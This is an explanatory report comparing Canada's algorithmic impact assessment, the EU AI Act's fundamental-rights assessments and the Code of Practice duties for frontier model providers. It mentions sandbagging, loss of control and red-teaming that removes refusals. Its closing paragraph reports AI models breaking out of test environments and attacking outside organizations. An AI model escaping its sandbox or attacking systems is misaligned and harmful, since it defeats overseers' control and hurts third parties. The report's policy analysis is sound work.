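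The scores fit the previous version of the tool, which had a maximum of 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points. On that scale, 30 points is 24 percent, just inside Level I. The mitigation score is 63 percent, well below the 80 percent needed for a deduction, but a deduction would have made no difference at Level I. Three more risk points, the value of one "Yes" in the code's example, would have raised the model to 26 percent and Level II.

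Those three points would have mattered, because at Level I the department did not have to arrange a peer review, complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus or notify the public. Under a safeguard described in its assessment, officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about it. This safeguard depends on clients, but a client who doesn't know that a model is sorting old claims has less reason to ask, and Level I did not require the department to tell anyone. The consequences may well have been minor for most people.

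The published file is useful to outsiders because it contains the answers as well as the result. A reader can see which capabilities the department ticked, its written explanations and how close the system came to the next level. For example, the department described the model's capability as "content generation", which the questionnaire defines broadly enough to include triage.

### How the questionnaire grew

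The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)* preserves an early version of the questionnaire, from when the directive was still a proposal. That version had about 57 questions, took 35 minutes, and scored a system on five criteria: impact on individuals and entities, impact on government institutions, data management, procedural fairness and complexity. The later tool replaced these with one risk score and one mitigation score. The ADR Association's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* reproduces an official description of the later tool, which by then had 48 risk questions and 33 mitigation questions.

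The directive requires its own review. The first review, in 2020–21, strengthened and clarified existing requirements, and the second, in 2021–22, produced guidance. The third, in 2022–23, made larger changes because the Secretariat's staff had found serious gaps. The original directive covered only services to people outside the government, so a department could screen job applicants with software it hadn't assessed. The 2023 text widened the scope, and Bitar and colleagues say that revelations about AI in federal hiring had increased the pressure to do so.

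They also found that the directive did not properly address why a department wanted to automate a decision. The Secretariat added questions about the reasons for automation, and the 2025 list covers whether the department considered a non-automated process and what would happen if it did not deploy the system. This brings the questionnaire closer to the environmental model, but a department can still explain its choice in a text box without measuring the alternatives.

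The third review also changed the rules on publication. The 2023 text required departments to publish the impact assessment and information about the peer review before launch. The old text did not require them to publish anything about the peer review or specify when it should take place, and it was unclear about when they had to release the assessment. The 2023 text also extended bias testing from the data to the model, since a model can introduce bias too. The staff paper recommended reviewing the directive every two years instead of every six months, because the shorter interval had caused practical problems. After these revisions, the previous version of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions.

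The fourth review began in 2024 and aimed to improve compliance, protect clients better and assess impacts more thoroughly, according to the Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The Secretariat proposed new questions about human rights, barriers for people with disabilities and who would suffer the most serious effects. It also wanted departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrode the system, and use these records to correct problems. One proposed question would have required a department to state whether the system's effectiveness in meeting clients' needs exceeded its potential impacts. That question does not appear in the spring 2025 list, so the department still describes benefits and harms without having to weigh them against each other.

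The May 2026 version has 14 more risk questions and 7 more mitigation questions than the previous version. Questions about the system itself used to carry no points and are now worth up to 17, although part of this increase may come from questions the Secretariat moved from other areas. Consultations are now worth 10 of 77 mitigation points, up from 2 of 46, which gives departments a stronger incentive to consult, though they can still earn the deduction without doing so. The 80 percent threshold and the 15 percent deduction stayed the same.

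The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed changing the duties as well. Its draft would extend public notice and staff training to Level I, and would require the responsible assistant deputy minister to approve Level I and II systems before launch. The employment insurance model would then have needed a public notice. The draft also removed an option that let departments publish a system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. But it dropped the duty to release government-owned source code, on the ground that no other federal rule still required this.

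The Secretariat also proposed that a related directive identify unacceptable uses of AI, which would address the fact that no score prohibits a system. Its examples included police action against people based only on a predicted probability of crime. *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a submission from the AI safety group AIGS Canada, went further and called for mandatory safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for its intended use) and safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation.

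The government issued the amended directive in June 2025. The advertising trade body IAB Canada's *Policy Summer Reading List* includes monitoring for fairness, bias and effects on human rights among the directive's main elements. Departments have continued to publish assessments under the directive. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists an assessment that the immigration department released in November 2025 and modified in March 2026, covering a model that helps officers process applications to extend study permits.

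## What does a fundamental-rights impact assessment ask?

A fundamental-rights impact assessment starts from people's rights, which are one item among many in Canada's questionnaire. The assessor uses a legal catalogue of rights to work out which ones a planned use of AI could affect, whose rights they are, and how badly the system could interfere with them. In the EU, the catalogue is the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds EU bodies, and member states when they apply EU law. It includes rights to non-discrimination, private life, personal data protection, social security and an effective remedy in court.

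### From a voluntary exercise to a legal duty

Companies that assessed their effects on human rights under the UN principles did so voluntarily. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) traces the newer AI assessments to that practice, to data protection assessments and to the Digital Services Act, an EU law that makes large online platforms assess risks to rights and society. Mantelero describes how the AI Act turned a policy tool into a legal obligation. A company that assesses itself voluntarily can choose which rights to study and in how much depth, but once assessments are mandatory, a regulator needs them to share enough structure to tell a careful one from a poor one.

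The Netherlands developed its own method before the EU did, following a scandal over childcare benefits. For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded repayments that ruined many families. It used a risk model to select applications for extra checks, and one of the model's risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. Later that year, researchers at Utrecht University published the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, which the interior ministry had commissioned.

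The Dutch assessment is a structured discussion among officials, lawyers and data specialists, and it produces no score. The team first discusses why the agency wants an algorithm and on what legal basis, then the data and the algorithm, and then how staff will use the output. The last part covers rights in seven steps. The team identifies the rights at stake, looks for specific legislation on them, and judges how serious the interference would be. It then states the aims of the project and considers whether the algorithm would achieve them, whether a less intrusive method would do, and whether the aims justify the interference. European courts judge limits on rights in much the same way.

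A team that went through these steps with the tax authority's model would have had to explain why nationality was a suitable and necessary indicator of fraud, which would have been hard. But a wrong suspicion did so much damage in large part because the authority demanded full repayment for small errors, and courts upheld this strict reading of the law for years. An assessment of the algorithm alone could have missed that.

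The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, developed a broader method called HUDERIA. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so an assessor also considers effects on elections or courts that no individual could easily complain about. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London first proposed it as part of an assurance framework they wrote for the Council. In November 2024 a Council of Europe committee adopted a version with four elements. An organization analyzes the context for risk factors, engages with people who may be affected, assesses the risks and impacts, and draws up a mitigation plan. It revisits this work as the system or its setting changes. HUDERIA is non-binding guidance.

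### What Article 27 requires

Article 27 of the AI Act is binding only on some deployers. The current text, which RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces, covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services. They must assess a system before they first use it if its purpose makes it high-risk, such as hiring, grading students, policing or deciding on benefits. Systems used in critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water or electricity, are exempt. The article also covers any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

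A supermarket chain that screens job applicants with high-risk software is therefore exempt, while a city council using the same software must carry out an assessment. The duty also depends on the system's provider. If the provider concludes that its system poses no significant risk, even though it is used in a sensitive area, the system is not high-risk and its deployers do not have to assess it. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), a paper from a Spanish consumer federation, lists the limited scope among the article's weaknesses.

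Article 27(1) has six elements. The table applies them to the welfare office from earlier sections, as if it were in an EU country.

| Required element | What the welfare office might write |
|---|---|
| (a) The deployer's processes in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose | The software sorts new claims into "approve" and "reject", and a caseworker signs each decision |
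| (b) The period and frequency of use | Every working day for three years |
| (c) The categories of people and groups likely to be affected in the specific context | Claimants and their children, and in particular people who write the national language poorly |
| (d) The specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account the provider's information | Wrongful rejections, which are more common among claimants with poor written language |
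| (e) Human oversight, according to the instructions for use | Caseworkers see the reasons for a recommendation and may overrule it |
| (f) What the deployer will do if the risks materialize, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms | A complaints desk, and a manager who can suspend the software |

The assessment leaves out several things that older ones include. The office does not have to compare the software with other options, as an American agency must when it plans a highway, or show that the software is necessary and proportionate, as the Dutch method requires. Element (f) concerns what happens after a risk has materialized, so human oversight is the only preventive measure on the list. No element sets a level of risk at which the office must give up the plan.

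The European Parliament's 2023 draft would have given equality bodies, consumer agencies and other stakeholders six weeks to comment, and barred deployers from using a system if they could not find a plan to mitigate its risks. Neither rule is in the final law, and Mantelero discusses the loss of the consultation rule. Recital 96, in the Act's preamble, still suggests involving stakeholders, but deployers may ignore it. *Proposing PaFRIA*, a preprint, builds a participatory version of the assessment on that suggestion.

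### Notification, updates and data protection

When the office has finished, it notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act, and sends in a completed template. It does not need the authority's approval or have to wait for a reply. Unlike the GDPR, the rules for this assessment do not require the office to consult a regulator about high risks. The office may be exempt from notifying if an authority has allowed the system onto the market early for exceptional reasons such as public security.

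Article 27 does not require deployers to publish the assessment. Another part of the Act requires public authorities to enter a summary of the findings in an EU database, but entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see. Banks and insurers have no such duty. The Act sets EU-wide maximum fines for breaching the general duties of deployers in Article 26, but not for breaching Article 27, so each member state decides the penalty for failing to do an assessment.

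The duty applies to the first use of a system. If the office later considers that any of the six elements has changed, it must update the information, but it has no fixed review date. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider has already carried out. This saves work when twenty municipalities buy the same product, but it also makes it easier to copy an assessment from a city with different claimants, even though element (c) covers the people affected "in the specific context".

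Most deployers that fall under Article 27 will also have to write a data protection impact assessment. Under the 2024 wording, which the consultancy DATUREX reproduces, the rights assessment "shall complement" the data protection assessment where the latter already met one of the obligations. Since July 2026, the article has instead let deployers cross-reference the data protection assessment or copy in the relevant parts. The new wording is clearer about what deployers may reuse, but it still requires a rights assessment with all six elements.

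### How to rate one right

Article 27 sets no method for measuring a risk to a right. The most developed method comes from Mantelero (2026), *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, a note that the European Commission's research department issued in May 2026 for scientists applying for EU funding. The note is not official EU guidance, though its method is meant to fit the AI Act. The approach had already spread beyond research ethics by January 2025, when the Catalan data protection authority presented a rights assessment model, according to DigiMed, the website of Mantelero's chair in Turin.

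The assessor takes one right at a time and rates four factors as low, medium, high or very high. *Probability* is how likely the harm is, and *exposure* is how many people it could reach. The assessor combines these into a rating of *likelihood*. *Gravity* is how bad the harm would be, and *effort* is how hard it would be to overcome and reverse. These combine into a rating of *severity*. The assessor then combines likelihood and severity to rate the overall impact on that right.

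Each of the three combinations uses a matrix. The one below is invented and serves for all three steps.

| | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| **Medium** | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| **High** | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| **Very high** | High | High | Very high | Very high |

For example, Article 21 of the Charter prohibits discrimination on several grounds, including language. Suppose the welfare office runs its software on old claims and finds that the software wrongly rejects 9% of valid claims from people who write the national language poorly, but 3% of valid claims from everyone else.

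1. Probability is high, because the gap has already appeared in the test. Exposure is medium, because about a fifth of claimants belong to the group. High and medium give a *high* likelihood.
2. Gravity is high, because a rejected family may lose its main income for months. Effort is high too, because an appeal is slow and the claimant has to write it in the language that caused the trouble. Severity is therefore *high*.
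3. High likelihood and high severity give a *high* overall impact.

The office now looks for ways to lower the impact level. It has the vendor stop the software from scoring free-text answers, and the gap narrows in a new test, so probability and likelihood both fall to medium. But medium likelihood and high severity still give a high impact, so the office also has to reduce the harm a wrong decision would cause. It offers appeal forms in other languages and pays a provisional benefit until a caseworker has rechecked the claim. Gravity and effort then fall to medium, which brings severity and the overall impact down to medium.

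The assessor repeats this for every right that the system may affect and keeps the results separate. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that the note does not reduce them to a single number. Suppose the office had stopped after the first round, with a high impact on non-discrimination, a medium impact on the right to a remedy and a low impact on data protection. The average would be medium, which would hide the discrimination. Storing one claimant's data carefully does not compensate another who lost an income because of poor spelling. Canada's tool, by contrast, combines all areas into one score.

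The levels are still judgments, and they depend heavily on how the assessor frames the question. The office rated exposure as medium because it counted the group as a share of all claimants. If it had asked how many people within the group the software could reach, the answer would have been nearly all of them, and exposure, likelihood and overall impact would all have been very high. Two offices with identical software and test results could therefore report levels one step apart (high and very high before the mitigation, or medium and high after it). An authority that compares assessments would need to read the reasons as well as the ratings.

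### The delay to December 2027

Article 27 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to December 2, 2027, along with most other rules for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose. The lawmakers' reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

If a system is on the market before the new date of December 2, 2027, the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of August 2, 2030, which would apply to the welfare office. A bank has no such deadline. If it buys a credit-scoring system in 2027 and its design does not change significantly, the bank may never have to assess the system. The preamble extends the same treatment to further units of the same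 type and model, which suggests that a second bank could start using that system in 2029 without an assessment.

The AI Office, with contributions from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, has drafted the template that deployers will have to complete. The European Commission announced the draft on November 16, 2026, in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, and comments are open until January 15, 2027. The questions follow the order of Article 27(1), and a draft explanatory notice covers, among other things, who must carry out an assessment and when. The AI Office also invited deployers to try the template on one of their own systems, and plans to turn the final version into an online tool.

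### Should the duty exist, and does it reach rights at all?

ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that industry actors proposed removing the duty during the Omnibus negotiations, and EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis by nine civil society groups, describes pressure to remove or replace it. ECNL and EDRi both campaigned against the Omnibus, so this account of the lobbying comes from one side. The obvious argument for removing the duty is that it duplicates existing work. A bank that scores loan applicants will normally have to write a data protection assessment anyway, and by law that assessment concerns people's "rights and freedoms" in general.

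EDRi answers that the two assessments differ in scope. Some effects on rights come from automation itself, from the design of a system or from data that isn't personal. If the welfare office closes its counters because software now handles the claims, people without internet access may lose their benefits, even if the office protects their personal data well. EDRi also says that most organizations focus on data security in their data protection assessments, as Mantelero also found. The groups accept cross-references that prevent real duplication, but they fear that a deployer will claim the data protection assessment already covers everything and skip the rest.

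The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, gives some idea of the risk. It combines the two assessments in 64 pages, with about 40 on data protection and the last five on fundamental rights. Page counts are a crude measure, since data protection law has many detailed requirements and the rights part consists mostly of compact matrices that the assessor fills in once for each right. Still, the data protection part will look like the main task to an assessor who is short of time.

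Inexperience may be as much of a problem as reluctance. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed providers, deployers and experts and found that many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to systematically assess or mitigate risks to fundamental rights. A template should help them, but it could also encourage them to treat the assessment as a checklist, which ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns against.

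Legal scholars have raised a deeper objection, about the wording of element (d). The deployer must describe "specific risks of harm", but harm is not the same as the violation of a right. Suppose the welfare office's software searched claimants' social media accounts and then approved every claim. Nobody would lose any money, and many claimants would never find out, but the office would have interfered with their private lives. Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, argue that element (d) can be read as requiring the deployer to assess whether a given use would break some legal obligation. On that reading, the deployer assesses the effect on fundamental rights only indirectly. Ferrigno and colleagues would have the assessor work through concrete scenarios of use, decide which rights each one promotes or sets back,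 and settle conflicts between rights by weighing them. Mantelero also criticizes the reference to harm.

Article 27 opens by requiring an assessment of "the impact on fundamental rights". An authority could interpret the six elements in light of that requirement and send back a report that mentions only money and delays. But the deployer has to fill in the six elements, and none of them requires the deployer to name a right.

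## What must providers of the most capable AI models assess under EU law?

Article 55 of the AI Act applies only to providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. They must assess the model itself and the large-scale harms that could follow from developing it, releasing it or using it in the EU. A deployer under Article 27 studies one planned use of a system, such as sorting benefit claims, but providers can't do this because a general-purpose model has no single planned use.

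### Which models and which risks

The legal definition of systemic risk determines much of what the provider must study. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, be able to spread at scale, and be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve.

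The word "specific" excludes many harms. Suppose the welfare office's software runs on a general-purpose model that treats claimants with poor spelling as less credible. A much weaker model might do the same, so the provider could argue that this risk is not specific to the most advanced models and leave it to the welfare office. Help with a complicated cyberattack is easier to classify as systemic, because weaker models can't provide it.

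Since no single test measures how capable a model is, the Act uses the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would need over 300 years to reach the threshold, and 10,000 such chips would need about 12 days.

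A provider can contest the presumption but has to show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to the Technology's Legal Edge blog post *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. The criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex XIII*, include the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) and the quality or size of the data set.

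A fixed threshold will capture more models each year as computation gets cheaper. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, in a statement included in the copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, but the July 27, 2026 version of the Act still sets it at 10^25.

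### Four duties and a voluntary code

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out four duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, which includes attacking it on purpose to find weaknesses
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

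These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Providers of older models have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Article 55 doesn't explain how to carry out an assessment or how much risk is too much. The Code of Practice is far more detailed. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the Code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, which should mean less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show the Commission some other adequate way of meeting them. The Harvard researcher Joel Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that these companies can also expect more requests for information.

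As of September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign because it believed the Code restricts innovation (Euronews, 2025). Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. The safety chapter matters to only some of the signatories, since most AI companies have no model advanced enough.

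### Identifying risks and writing scenarios

A signatory first writes a safety framework, which describes its risk tiers, the safeguards each tier requires and who is responsible for them. The signatory also estimates when one of its models will pass the highest tier any of them has reached so far. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release.

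The provider runs quick tests while developing the model, at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. Before release, it carries out a full assessment, identifying the risks, analyzing each one and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

Every provider must assess four specified risks, whose selection is part of a longer dispute about which harms count:

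- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The provider must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives examples to consider, such as risks to privacy, non-discrimination, the environment and democratic processes. But the provider decides which of them are systemic and can drop the rest.

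Suppose a provider is about to release a new model. The figures in this example are invented. Cyberattacks are among the specified risks, so the provider can't leave them out. The Code requires it to write scenarios, such as this one: "A criminal group with modest skills uses the model to find an unknown flaw in software that many European hospitals share, then writes an attack that locks the records of 100 hospitals in one night."

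### Testing the model and estimating the risk

The provider begins the analysis with information that doesn't depend on its own model, such as records of past attacks on hospitals, interviews with security experts and the abilities of rival models. It uses this information to design the model evaluations.

A test can understate what a model can do. The model may refuse a request that an attacker would rephrase successfully, or it may lack a tool that a customer would give it. The Code therefore requires evaluators to work at least as hard to draw out the model's abilities as the misuser in the scenario would. They should have access to a version with the fewest safeguards, and they must reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms (*sandbagging*). Under the Code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. The provider's staff must also do open-ended testing, since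 a fixed set of tasks reveals only the abilities that somebody thought to test for.

In the example, the evaluators build two simulated networks, one for a small company and one for a well-defended hospital. The model, with its refusals removed, breaks into the company's network in 62 percent of attempts and the hospital's in 38 percent.

These scores don't show how likely a real attack is. To estimate that, the provider models the steps from the criminals' first request to the locked records, including the chance that a group completes each step given that it has completed the earlier ones.

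| Step | Chance without the model | Chance with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Find a usable flaw | 20% | 60% |
| Turn the flaw into a working attack | 25% | 50% |
| Reach 100 hospitals before anyone stops the attack | 10% | 20% |
| **Complete all three steps** | **0.5%** | **6%** |

The last row is the product of the other three. If ten groups try this every year, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.05 to 0.6 a year, or from one every 20 years to one every 20 months. The provider also has to estimate severity, and it expects each attack to cost €300 million and probably kill some patients.

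Such a calculation is easier to check than a label such as "moderate", because a critic can dispute each number. But a test on a practice network is only indirect evidence for the chance of success against real hospitals, and the number of groups is little more than a guess. If 30 groups try, the risk triples. The Code doesn't require figures. A provider may use labels such as "moderate" or "critical", or a matrix of probability and impact, so the AI Office may be unable to compare two companies' estimates.

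### The rule against proceeding

For the four specified risks, the provider must define risk tiers in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the provider has to include at least one that the model hasn't reached. The fictional provider's framework has these tiers for cyberattacks:

| Tier | What the model can do | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find known flaws in small programs | Train the model to refuse harmful requests |
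| 2 | Break into the practice company in at least 50% of attempts | Also monitor use and block suspicious accounts |
| 3 | Break into the practice hospital in at least 50% of attempts | Also limit advanced cyber functions to vetted users, and show that the model would lead to fewer than 0.2 successful attacks a year |
| 4 | Break into the best-defended industrial networks in at least 50% of attempts | Not release the model, because no known safeguards are good enough |

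The model's score of 38 percent on the hospital test puts it in Tier 3 rather than Tier 2, because the Code requires a safety margin. The margin allows for tests that miss some of a model's abilities, for improvements after the assessment and for safeguards that fail. The provider has set it at 15 percentage points, so Tier 3 begins at 35 percent instead of 50. Without further safeguards, the model would lead to 0.6 attacks a year, three times the limit, so its risk is unacceptable.

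Under the Code, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or if the provider can foresee that they soon won't be, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary, and improve the safeguards before assessing the model again. Neither Canada's directive nor Article 27 has a comparable rule. A recall works best when customers reach the model through the provider's servers, because the provider can't get back copies that people have already downloaded.

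The fictional provider postpones the release. It adds a filter that detects requests for attack code, and it limits the strongest cyber functions to security firms whose identity it has checked. Its testers then try to get around these safeguards, and conclude that nine of the ten criminal groups would get no useful help. Those nine have a 0.5 percent chance of success each, and the tenth still has 6 percent:

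(9 × 0.005) + (1 × 0.06) = 0.105 attacks a year

This is below the limit of 0.2. The provider again applies a margin, in case the safeguards work less well in practice, and assumes they stop only eight groups. The result is 0.16, still below the limit, so the provider may release the model if its other systemic risks and the overall risk are also acceptable. If it had assumed they stop only seven, the result would have been 0.215 and the provider would have had to delay the release.

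The decision therefore depends on a margin, tiers and a limit that the provider chose. The Code requires these to be "appropriate" and requires the provider to justify them, but it doesn't set a maximum number of attacks or deaths. In Canada, the government sets the boundaries between levels. A common limit would be hard to set while methods for estimating these risks are so new, but without one, a company with a high tolerance for risk can follow the Code's procedure and still release a model that a more cautious company would hold back.

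The provider must also protect the model from theft, since a thief could run it without the filter. The Code lists measures such as encrypting the model and restricting access to it. At a minimum, the defenses should take account of an outside team comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A model is exempt from the security measures if it is less capable than one anybody can already download.

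### What goes into the Model Report

The provider explains its decision to the AI Office in the Model Report. The most important part is a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. In the example, one such condition might be evidence that the safeguards stop fewer than eight of the ten groups.

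The report also describes the model, its expected uses, the decision to proceed, the safeguards and their limits, and how the provider plans to develop the model over the next six months. It includes all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks. For each evaluation, the provider adds at least five randomly chosen samples of the testers' inputs and the model's responses, and the AI Office may ask for more. These samples help the Office see, for instance, whether the model failed a hacking task because it lacked the skill or because the test software crashed.

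The provider must send the AI Office the report by the time it places the model on the market, with no redactions except those required by national security law. It does not need the Office's approval. If the Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The Office may still be reading the report when millions of people are using the model. The Code has no equivalent of the GDPR's prior consultation.

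A provider has to update the report when it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The Code gives these examples:

- One of the conditions that the provider named in advance has come true.
- The model's abilities or tendencies have changed, for example because it has new tools or more computing time for each task.
- People use the model in materially different ways.
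- A serious incident or a near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New research suggests that the original tests were inaccurate.

If the provider itself makes the change, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before release. The fictional provider would have to do this before letting its model work on a single task for several days, since a longer run might raise the hospital score.

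For its most capable models, a provider also has to send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's abilities and tendencies haven't changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. The second exception makes sense when the new model replaces the old one, but the old model will usually remain in use for some time.

### Access for outside evaluators

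Independent evaluators, as well as the provider's own staff, must test the model before release. They must not depend on the provider financially or otherwise, and they need expertise in the risk they are testing for. The provider must give them enough time, computing power and information, and deep enough access to the model, to run the test. The provider can go ahead without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Few organizations can test a model's ability to attack a hospital, so providers might use this exception quite often.

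After release, the provider must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Where available, they also get the model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes while working on a problem. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules, and normally may not delay their publications by more than 30 business days. These terms give researchers much more than they get as ordinary customers, but the provider sets the selection criteria and decides how many evaluators are enough.

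### Models that are "similarly safe"

A provider can skip several of these steps when a model is similar to one that it has already assessed. The older model serves as a *safe reference model*. The new one counts as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a given risk if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The provider foresees no materially different scenario for that risk.
2. The new model scores no higher on quick tests of general ability and of abilities related to the risk, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
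3. The provider knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

The provider of such a model does not need outside evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If the model meets the conditions for every risk the provider identified, the provider also does not have to report every six months or publish a summary of its Model Report.

The exemption saves work when a company releases a smaller and cheaper version of an existing model. It is less convincing when a company releases many models in a row. If the model in the example scored 38 percent on the hospital test, a successor with 39 percent might count as similarly safe. Once the provider has assessed and reported on the successor, it can become the reference for a third model with 40 percent. After 12 such small steps, the score would reach 50 percent without any new outside evaluation for cyberattacks. An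 attentive AI Office would probably notice, because it receives all the reports, and under the Code, providers are supposed to interpret its terms in light of the aim of reducing risk. But the Code doesn't limit how many times a provider can do this.

The chain has another weak point at its start. A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can be a reference model without having gone through the full assessment, as long as the provider has no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

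### Incident reports and what the public sees

If the attack on the hospitals happens after all, the provider must send the AI Office an initial report. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from the day the provider learns that its model was involved.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
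| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider sends further reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report explains the root cause, including what the model produced and which safeguards failed. The same deadlines apply when the provider only reasonably suspects that its model played a part. But a provider that rarely looks for signs of misuse will learn of an incident later, so its deadline will be later.

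The public sees far less than the AI Office. A provider must publish summaries of its safety framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it may remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken the safeguards. Article 55 requires the authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential. In the example, a full description of the filter would help criminals get around it, so some secrecy is justified. But the provider could state in its summary that the risk is acceptable without revealing the limit of 0.2 attacks or the margin, and readers could not judge whether they agree. Canada's published questionnaires at least include the individual answers.

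### Enforcement since August 2026

For the rules' first year, the AI Office could only talk to providers about how they complied. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, it can require a provider to hand over documents and information. If these aren't sufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the provider must give them access, which may include the source code.

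*Article 93* also lets the European Commission ask a provider to mitigate a risk if the Commission's own evaluation has led to a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as well. If the provider offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. The Commission must hear the provider before it imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

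In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Its capacity may also limit what it can do. Christoph judges that the AI Office has far too few staff for its tasks, and that even fewer outside experts are qualified to evaluate these models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

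The Commission's formal powers probably matter most when a provider is reluctant to cooperate. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported in August 2026 that the EU had sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine a provider just for refusing to let it evaluate a model.

Within weeks, the Commission made its first reported use of the new powers. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), it asked selected developers, which it did not name, about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission soon had two specific cases to examine. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing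 and attacked three organizations.

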